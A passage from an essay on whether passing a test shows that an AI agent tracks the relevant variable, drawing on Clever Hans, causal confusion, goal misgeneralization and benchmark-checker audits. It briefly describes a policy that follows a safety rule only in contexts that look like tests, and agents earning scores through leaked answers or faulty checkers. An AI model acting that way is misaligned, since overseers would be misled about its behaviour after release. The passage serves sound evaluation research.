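Passing a test can still be evidence of tracking, because whether a pass raises or lowers the probability of T depends on what else the robot might be. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, which picks a bay at random, and each of the four has a prior of 1/4. The random robot has about one chance in a million of a perfect score, so the test all but eliminates it, and the probability of T rises from 0.25 to 0.312. For an evaluator who has never noticed the lamp and considers only T and F, with equal priors, the same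 20 successes raise the probability of T from 0.5 to about 0.75. This evaluator's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the most likely explanation.

It might seem that a long enough test would settle the matter anyway. If the three success rates were known exactly, it would: after 10,000 episodes, a robot with a success rate close to 95% would almost certainly be T. But evaluators don't usually know in advance how well each possible non-tracker would do. Consider a clumsy lamp-follower. In 1,000 episodes it reaches the right bay 980 times, drops the crate on 30 of those trips and brings it back 950 times. Its success rate is 95%, exactly the same as T's. For any particular sequence of s successes in n episodes, both agents have the probability

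0.95ˢ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ˢ

so the sequence can't shift the odds between them, however long it is. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) has a general definition that fits this case: two hypotheses about an agent are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they give the same probabilities to everything the evaluator might observe. As the paper notes, hypotheses that are equivalent in this sense may still differ outside the evaluation.

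When the crate is in the right-hand bay and the lamp is lit over the left one, P, F and the clumsy lamp-follower all go left and fail. T succeeds about 95% of the time, provided that it misses crates no more often in such episodes than in others. A single success would therefore rule out the other three agents. But the lamp marks the wrong bay in only 20 in 1,000 episodes of the original test, so a sample of 20 episodes has a 67% chance of containing no such episode. Each also has the same weight in the overall score as any other episode.

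### Block's machine

To judge how much to worry about non-trackers that nobody has built, an evaluator can use a thought experiment that helps separate what is possible from what is likely. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that line, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

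The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that no pattern of behaviour guarantees it.

Block considers the objection that such a machine could never exist. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list would have (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. His main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

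Someone who doubts a particular test result can't use that reply. An evaluator wants to know whether this robot, which was produced by ordinary training, tracks the crate. That a non-tracker could get the same score shows only that the score doesn't prove tracking, and no finite test could prove it in that sense. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, holds that a benchmark fails if a system that lacks the target mechanism can satisfy it. If "can" covers everything logically possible, every benchmark fails and the criterion is useless. It becomes useful when limited to systems that someone might plausibly have built or trained, as in the twenty-episode calculation. That calculation would assign a prior close to zero to Block's machine but not to the lamp-follower.

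Block's machine also differs from the lamp-follower in that its list includes a sensible reply to every question the judge could have asked, not only those the judge did ask. A robot with a similar list, giving the correct bay for every possible camera image, would go to the right when someone moved the crate to the right. By the behavioural definition it would track the crate, whether or not it counts as intelligent. An evaluator should worry about a far smaller table, perhaps small enough to fit on an ordinary disk, that contains the correct action for the test episodes and nothing dependable for any others.

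### Does a large and varied test leave no room?

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logical point but argues that a practical test can rule the machine out. Suppose the judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones, and an agent counts as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of them. An agent without that capacity has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of responding sensibly in three-quarters of 1,000 such conversations. A good result on a random sample is therefore excellent evidence of how the agent would do across all possible conversations, including those the judge did not draw.

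Shieber notes that a machine that knew the questions in advance would need to store only those answers, but one that must be ready for a random question needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately huge overestimate. A memorising machine of that size could handle only about 670 bits of conversation, or around 140 words of English, which takes less than a minute to say. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he reduces the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large store. With a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

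Shieber's argument rules out memorising machines, and a large hidden test set similarly works against an agent that has learned the answers to particular questions. But the lamp-follower needs hardly any memory, because its whole policy is "go to the light", however many episodes it faces. The sampling argument does not exclude it either. A random sample shows roughly what share of situations an agent handles, but not which ones it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds in 98% of all possible situations may fail every time the lamp and the crate are in different places, if those situations make up the other 2%.

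The kind of variety matters more than the amount. If the evaluator placed the crate and lit the lamp independently, each on either side half the time, the lamp-follower would succeed in about half the episodes and have about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in 20 out of 20. The objection is right about tests like that, and theorems show when a sufficiently varied family of tasks requires tracking. But a test can vary the floor, the lighting and the size of the crate across thousands of episodes while the lamp still indicates the correct side in nearly all of them.

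Short tests seem to work when people examine one another, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone set, that nobody with a common misunderstanding would answer all correctly. A keystone set is a valid test for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people do.

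In one study, seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, correctly defined 94% of the concepts they were asked about, such as a type of rhyme or a term from game theory. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The reasoning applies to any system whose likely errors are unfamiliar, because an examiner who relies on experience with people will look for the wrong ways of passing the test without tracking the relevant variables.

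### Is tracking the simplest explanation?

If a robot keeps arriving at the bay with the crate, an evaluator might infer that the robot tracks the crate's location, because that seems to be the simplest explanation. Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

But how simple a description is depends on which concepts are already available. "It goes to the crate" is short for someone who already has the concept of a crate. A learning algorithm that starts from pixels has to build a crate detector that works across angles, distances and lighting, whereas a bright spot on one side of the image is easy to detect. The evaluator wants to know what training produced, so what matters is what is simple for the learning algorithm.

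Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a formula. They treat a neural network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the extra information needed to correct the rule's predictions. Leaving out what is the same for every rule, the expected length for N training examples is

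L(rule) + N × D(rule)

where L is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples, L dominates and the learner prefers a simple rule. With many, D dominates and the learner prefers an accurate one. If a tracking rule is longer than a proxy rule but more accurate, the learner switches to it when N exceeds

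(L(tracking) − L(proxy)) / (D(proxy) − D(tracking))

For instance, if the tracking rule takes 5,000 more bits to write down than the proxy but saves 0.05 bits per example, an agent would use the proxy until it had trained on 100,000 examples, then switch to the tracking rule.

In the crate warehouse, however, the lamp-follower is the better explanation of the training data by this measure at every sample size, because the lamp rule is both shorter and more accurate than T's rule. The lamp is right 98% of the time, while T finds the crate only 95% of the time.

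More data can even lead a learner away from the variable it should follow. Marty and colleagues describe a case in which the most accurate rule also uses cues peculiar to the training environments. That rule is complicated, so a learner with limited data adopts the simpler, robust rule, while one with enough data learns the cues as well. They tested the theory on networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit in an image was smaller or larger than five. The digits' colours were a simple cue, and small watermarks were a complicated one. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

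A rule that ignores the relevant observations can be even simpler. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes a controller for simulated walking robots and reports that it is competitive on the usual benchmarks. The controller has only tens of parameters and uses no sensor feedback, so a computer can calculate all the desired joint positions before the robot takes a step. Simplicity is therefore not a reason to infer from the robot's walking that its controller senses the ground.

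What an agent learns depends on how it is trained as well as on simplicity. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives a proof, within its model of training, that a task has only one strictly correct feature but many shortcuts. The large number of shortcuts doesn't make it likely that training will find one. In the same model, training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the correct feature. An evaluator who knows how an agent was trained may therefore have better grounds for a prior on whether it tracks the relevant variables than one who only counts the possible shortcuts.

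### When deployment resembles the test

The remaining objection is that all of this is true but does not matter, because the owner needs the agent to succeed only in conditions like those of the test.

When conditions stay the same, the owner needs only the success rate, and tracking can even be a disadvantage. According to Cherep and colleagues, noisy sensors sharply reduced the performance of learned walking policies, while the controller without sensor feedback kept working, so an owner with a noisy sensor might reasonably prefer the agent that ignores it.

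The difficulty is knowing whether deployment resembles the test. The two will always differ somehow, so they need to be alike in the respects that affect the agent. The lamp-follower is affected by the lamps and not by the floor, but its owner can't learn that from the success score. Cherep and colleagues reply similarly to people who say that the ends justify the means, arguing that information about how an agent succeeds is often the best available guide to what it will achieve once conditions change.

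Deploying an agent can change the conditions it works under. In another of Cherep and colleagues' examples, two customer service agents both leave customers satisfied. One asks questions and works out a solution, and the other immediately offers a full refund. They score the same at first, but customers may learn that complaining gets them a refund, and the second agent would then face many more complaints than it did in the test.

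Finally, an agent may respond to the difference between testing and deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a small proof that an average score can hide this. Suppose one policy shows a desirable behaviour, such as following a safety rule, every time in contexts that look like tests and never in contexts that look like deployment. Another shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both policies average 50%, and more runs in the same proportions won't distinguish them. If the evaluator used only contexts that look like tests, the first policy would score 100% and the second 50%, so the evaluator would choose the policy that never follows the rule after release.

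## How agents pass without tracking

A tracker and a non-tracker can get the same score, but how often this happens with real agents, and how it comes about, are separate questions. Researchers have documented many cases of a proxy artifact, which is a pass that comes from a proxy or from some feature of the test instead of from tracking. Sorting the cases by where the fault lies is useful because the remedies differ. If a cue in the surroundings correlates with the decisive variable, the evaluator has to separate the two. If an agent can do the task well without the structure the evaluator has in mind, the evaluator needs a different task. If the scoring gives credit for the wrong outcomes, the scoring needs fixing.

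### A cue that correlates with the variable

One of the oldest documented cases is Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 seemed able to read, spell, do arithmetic and work out the day of the week for a given date. He tapped his answers with his right forefoot and got a piece of bread or carrot for each correct one. His owner, Mr von Osten, seems to have sincerely believed that he had taught the horse to think.

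In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested this. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present knew it. He alternated the two so that tiredness or a bad mood couldn't explain the difference in Hans's results. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both numbers. They then repeated each test when both men knew the answer.

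| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Find a written word among several | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans nearly always passed the ordinary demonstration, a task-success test in which the questioner knew the answer. To find out what the horse was relying on, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he couldn't. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly to see the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right number of taps, von Osten unknowingly jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The other people for whom Hans answered correctly made the same movements.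 Pfungst then made them on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

Pfungst's account also shows how easily a check can go wrong. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse saw nobody. Counted that way, Hans was right in about 53% of the tests in which he didn't see the questioner, which would have been good evidence that he didn't need to see him. In another series, Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper had been standing nearby and knew those four answers.

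When the questioner knows the answer, the answer determines when the questioner's head moves. Under those conditions the head movement is a measurement of the answer, much as the lamp is a measurement of the crate's location when pressure plates control the lamp. It is only a proxy if the conditions also include questioners who don't know the answer. Von Osten claimed that Hans could calculate, which would require Hans to answer correctly even when the questioner didn't know the answer. The "Clever Hans effect" is now a common name for success that comes from an unintended cue.

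Software that learns by imitation can make a similar mistake. In behavioural cloning, a developer trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed, then lets the network act in the expert's place. In an example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. The light predicts the expert's braking very well, but it is an effect of braking. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

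De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the observations. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. Networks trained without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached it. In Pong, the networks given the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse. They also cite results from a driving simulator, in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

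These networks' prediction scores were misleading, but a task-success test revealed the problem as soon as the networks had to play or drive, because their own actions broke the correlation they relied on. A task-success test does not reveal the problem when the correlation holds whatever the agent does. The lamp-following robot, for example, can go to the wrong bay any number of times without affecting the lamps.

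Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. An evaluator who watched them play only the original levels would have seen nothing wrong, because going to the end of those levels always led to the coin.

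*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) reports that agents that played Pong well were relying on the position of the opponent's paddle. The program controlling the opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agents played much worse, although they could still see the ball. Pong had been a standard test for learning agents for about a decade, and a winning score had seemed fairly clear evidence that an agent followed the ball.

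### Good predictions without the law behind them

In the coin and paddle cases, the evaluator had the right variable in mind and the agent used a stand-in for it. An evaluator can also be wrong about what the task requires. This happens easily with predictions, because people tend to assume that a good predictor knows why things happen.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and on systems it hadn't seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) Someone who saw only this score might think the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the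 product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

To find out, they briefly trained the network on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Force follows directly from masses and positions, so a network that already worked with Newton's law should need few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula made no physical sense, and the program found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass. When they repeated the search with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program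 found Newton's law every time.

Some recordings of motion don't allow any learner to identify the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object that circles a fixed centre. Suppose the pull towards the centre either weakens with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to it, and the two laws give the same pull at a distance of 1. At that distance and the right speed, the object follows the same circle with the same timing under both laws. If the two laws were equally likely to begin with, they remain equally likely after a perfect recording of any length.

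If an experimenter instead releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, it initially accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, its distances from the centre under the two laws differ by about 0.138. If the instrument's readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the experimenter will identify the right law about 75% of the time from a single release and more than 99% of the time from the average of 16 releases.

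This can't be the whole explanation for Vafa and colleagues' result, because their orbits weren't all circles. A force that weakens with the square of the distance puts the sun at one focus of an elliptical orbit, while a force that grows with distance would put it at the ellipse's centre, so the training data contained evidence about the force law. But the network could predict orbits well without using forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go next.

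In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit study with evidence that a network may do this. They first found a problem with the original network's inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained network's representations of the bins, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions only roughly can't compute the distances between objects very well, let alone the forces.

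They therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions each network was given. Then they used a probe, a simple model trained to read a variable out of a network's internal activity. In a network given only the last two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's equations but too few to fit an ellipse. In a network given 100 positions, the probe's R² was only about 0.9 for force but about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse.

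The networks that saw more positions also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. An evaluator who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses, just as the stricter pass mark in the warehouse selected the robot that follows the lamp.

The reply shows that a network of this general type can represent force and gives a plausible reason why the original one didn't, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. The two studies use different evidence. Vafa and colleagues looked at how a network learns a new task, while a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the task by using a single time interval between positions, and that a probe requires researchers to know what to look for.

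A model that contains a physical quantity may not use it, and the difference can affect its predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the motion of pendulums and springs one step ahead from images, then ran them for 400 steps on their own predictions. For the angle of a simple pendulum, a standard model had a root mean square error of 0.88 radians (about 50 degrees), compared with 0.22 radians for a model that generated each step from learned equations of motion. They also found that a model could improve at estimating a physical quantity without improving its long forecasts.

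This suggests that longer tests can sometimes distinguish models that use the right structure from those that don't. But evaluators can't rely on longer tests, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment the ellipse-fitting networks were also better at long forecasts. Such a network is good enough for predicting next week's position of a planet in an undisturbed orbit, but not for predicting what would happen if a rocket changed the planet's course.

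### Why training stops at the proxy

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far, and one of their results helps explain how proxies arise. About 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal. The researchers then trained the networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal, and the original training did little to reward recovering the rest.

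Training adjusts an agent according to a reward or an error, which usually contains no information about why an action was right. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level get the same reward, so which behaviour an agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Running to the right until the level ends is presumably easier than recognizing a small object against changing backgrounds.

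An agent can keep relying on a proxy that is sometimes wrong, because once it has learned the proxy, it makes few mistakes to learn from. Suppose the crate robot trains in the original warehouse. At first it picks a bay at random and fails in about 500 of every 1,000 episodes. Once it has learned to follow the lamp, it fails in only 20 of every 1,000, and only those failures give it a reason to look for the crate. A robot that used both the lamp and its view of the crate might do better, but it would have to learn when to ignore the lamp from those few failures.

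In imitation learning, a network can learn to copy the previous action because people don't change what they are doing very often. If a driver does the same thing in 95% of video frames as in the frame before, a network that copies the previous action will be right 95% of the time without using any information about the road. It will be wrong in the other 5%, which include the moments when the driver starts to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this problem as a widespread form of causal confusion and proposes a remedy that needs no access to the environment during training.

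De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to put the agent in situations where following the proxy and following the right variable have different results. With n input variables, the expert might be using any of 2ⁿ sets of variables, so they trained one network that could act on any of these sets. They then either let it act on different sets and looked at which earned the most reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the different versions of the policy disagreed. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change the state in which an episode starts to find out which inputs the learner should ignore. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides an input that influences the expert, though they demonstrate it only on two simple control tasks.

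An agent is unlikely to rely on a proxy if the proxy fails often enough in training and the right variable is not much harder to learn. To make the proxy fail, the developer has to know about it, or at least vary the training conditions enough to break correlations that nobody has noticed. If the training and test episodes come from the same source, both will usually contain the same correlations.

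### Scoring that gives credit for the wrong outcomes

The CoinRun agents did get the coin in the original levels. With other tests, an agent can pass without doing anything that deserves credit.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how an agent deals with simulated customers, such as those of an airline. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and it must follow the company's rules. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database does not contain the change.

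An agent that does nothing will also leave the database as it was. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, passed 35%. The correct action in these tasks depends on whether the rules allow what the customer wants. Like the robot that always goes left, the empty agent did the same thing every time, and it used neither the rules nor the customer's message.

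The program correctly determined that the database was in the right state. The mistake was to treat an unchanged database as evidence that the agent had applied the rules. The overall success rate of 38% also doesn't show that the empty agent passed only the tasks that require no change. Reporting those tasks separately would make this clear, because the agent would score 100% on them and 0% on the rest. An evaluator could also require the agent to tell the customer why the request isn't possible.

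Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the relevant capability succeed and agents without it fail. It has outcome validity if a passing score means that the agent succeeded. The airline test lacked task validity. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair bugs in real software, lacked outcome validity because a faulty repair could pass its tests. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were wrong as a result. When they examined ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

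Robotics has the same problem with outcome validity. In simulated tests, a short program called a success checker uses the simulation's state to determine whether the robot has done what it was told. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three current benchmarks. They had a language model read each instruction and the checker's code, and suggest situations in which the checker's verdict might not match the instruction. The model then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original checker. A second model, which saw the instruction, the images and the verdict but not the code, judged whether the robot had done the task.

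Of 568 suggested situations, 183 produced the verdict that the first model had predicted, but the second model rejected about two-thirds of these, often because the images didn't show a clear mistake. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. In 40 cases the checker passed a robot that hadn't done the task. One robot had to shake a bottle, but it passed after only lifting the bottle 3 cm. Another had to put a computer mouse on a stand. It passed while still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand, because the checker tested whether the gripper had received the command to open, not whether it had let go.

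In the other 21 cases, the checker rejected a real success. One instruction was to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker also required both to be in the centre of the table. In another task, a robot put a stapler on a mat as instructed but failed because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. Errors like these also affect tests of tracking, because a robot that responds correctly to where the stapler is will look as if it doesn't.

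Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and used both versions to score the same runs by existing robot policies. The effect differed among the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | False passes found | Real successes rejected | Change in policies' success rates after repair, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | −2.7 to −3.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 0 to −3.8 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | +0.9 to +9.1 |

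Faulty scoring therefore does not always inflate robots' success rates. The policies' rankings did not change in any of the three benchmarks, so the old scores can still be used to identify the best policy overall. They are much less reliable for claims about a particular skill. In a bell-pressing task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5 lost all its successes because its gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. A third policy kept all of its successes.

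A robot that falsely passes a test may still be tracking the relevant variable. X-VLA lowered its gripper towards the bell before stopping too soon, so it may well have located the bell. But the pass was no evidence that it could ring a bell, and an evaluator would need other evidence of tracking.

The developers had missed these defects because they had mostly tested the checkers on demonstrations by a scripted expert. When the expert sends the command to open the gripper, it also lets go of the object, so checking the command works as well as checking the fingers. A less capable robot may send the command while the object is stuck or at the wrong height. Like the lamp-following robot, the checker relied on a proxy that was reliable in every case anyone had tried. A proxy of this kind was the main cause of 16 of the 61 defects. Most of the others came from conditions that the checker had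 left out or added.

The audit probably missed some defects because the first model generated at most four situations per task, and Song and colleagues counted only mistakes that were clear from the images.

### Leaked answers and loopholes

Tests that give agents files, web access and repeated feedback create further ways to pass. An agent might find a published solution, find the answer in its working files, work it out from the feedback, or change something that affects its own score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a shortcut spoils a result only if the test made it available, the agent used it, and the agent received credit for the result. If an agent opens a file that contains the answer but submits its own work, the score is still sound.

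An agent can pass without tracking the relevant variables even when it follows the rules. Searching the web is a normal part of many tasks, but if the search turns up a solution to the exact problem, success no longer shows that the agent could have solved it on its own. A faulty scoring program may also give full marks to an empty or invalid answer, even if the agent didn't intend to exploit the fault.

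Shao and colleagues measure the damage as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. If scores run from 0 to 1, a G of 1 means that the agent owed its whole score to the shortcut. They used a language model to examine 2,385 records of runs from 15 benchmarks, and checked its findings against the records. In the two benchmarks that they highlight, they found evidence of shortcuts and their use in about two-thirds of the runs or tasks. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, G was between 0.45 and 1.00. These figures don't show how common the problem is across all benchmarks, but they do show that it can account for most of a score.

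When an agent has seen a leaked answer, it is harder to tell whether the agent used it, because the agent might have reached the same answer anyway. An evaluator can replace the leaked answer with a wrong one in the same form and see whether the agent repeats it. But an agent that ignores the leak may still answer from memory, without obtaining the evidence that the task was supposed to require. Shao and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a capability only if an agent needs that capability to succeed at the test.

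## When success does require tracking

If an agent can succeed on a test only by tracking a variable, a good score shows that it tracks that variable. This is the strongest reply to the underdetermination argument. A single score may be consistent with both tracking and not tracking, but perhaps no agent could do well across many varied tasks without tracking. Several researchers have proved theorems to this effect.

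The tasks have to vary in the right way, though. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops. An agent that always follows the left wall reaches the end of every such maze, so it would score perfectly on any number of them without any information about where the exit is. A theorem therefore has to specify how the tasks vary and how well the agent must do on them. Most of these theorems measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best achievable.

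### Response incentives

The simplest case is an agent that makes one decision optimally. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as responding to a variable X if, in at least one situation, setting X from outside would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. An optimal agent's decision must then depend on X, however its developers built or trained the agent.

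To find response incentives, an analyst draws a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, what the agent observes, and what determines its score. The analyst then deletes the arrow into the decision from any observation that adds no information about the score beyond what the other observations provide. A response incentive on a variable X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from X to the decision.

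Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the applicant's education and therefore the grade. Gender affects none of these, so the analyst deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path from race through the school to the prediction remains, so the predictor may have an incentive to respond to race even though it never observes it. It has no incentive to respond to gender, which it does observe. If the university withholds the name of the school, the predictor can't have an incentive to respond to race either.

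In the crate robot's task, a chain leads from the crate to the camera image and on to the choice of bay, so a response incentive on the crate's location is possible. Whether there is one depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Suppose each bay holds the crate half the time and a schedule controls the lamps. The lamp marks the correct bay 98% of the time, the camera image indicates the correct bay 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the lamp is correct is

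(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

The best policy is to follow the lamp every time and ignore the crate. There is no response incentive on the crate, and the agent with zero regret does not track it.

With a better camera that is correct 99% of the time, the image is more likely to be correct when it disagrees with the lamp (with probability about 0.67), so every optimal policy follows the image and responds to the crate. But the lamp-follower still succeeds in 98% of episodes, when the best possible rate is 99%. A response incentive constrains only optimal policies, so it doesn't rule out this robot. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and that the analyst has to know the causal relationships beforehand. Responding is also weaker than tracking, because an agent responds if its decision changes in even one situation,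 whether or not the change is appropriate.

### Good regulators

An older and seemingly much stronger result comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. As stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem is that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be homomorphic images of the system. A homomorphic image is roughly a simplified copy, in which one state of the regulator may stand for several states of the system.

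The theorem proves less than the claim. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and the original version assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem really establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, so the robot that always goes left would count as a model of a warehouse where the crate is always on the left.

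*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, including agents that see only part of their environment. Let x be the agent's internal state and y the state of its environment. An observer chooses a set G of acceptable combinations (x, y), such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

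The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

After each action and sensor reading, the agent moves to a new internal state, and the set of environment states it now treats as possible must include every state that could have followed from the old set. Virgo and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the system never leaves R. Any agent that regulates successfully can therefore be interpreted as updating its beliefs sensibly and acting on them.

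The theorem applies both to agents that track variables and to agents that don't, so it can't distinguish between them. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, namely that the door is somewhere in R. This interpretation is consistent but trivial. The observer of a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects would instead attribute beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, because the observer chooses G and R.

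In this framework, success requires tracking if two environment states both keep occurring while the agent succeeds, and no single action is acceptable in both. The agent's action depends only on its internal state x, so x must differ between the two environment states. The theorems about memory below make this argument quantitative.

### Adapting to changed conditions

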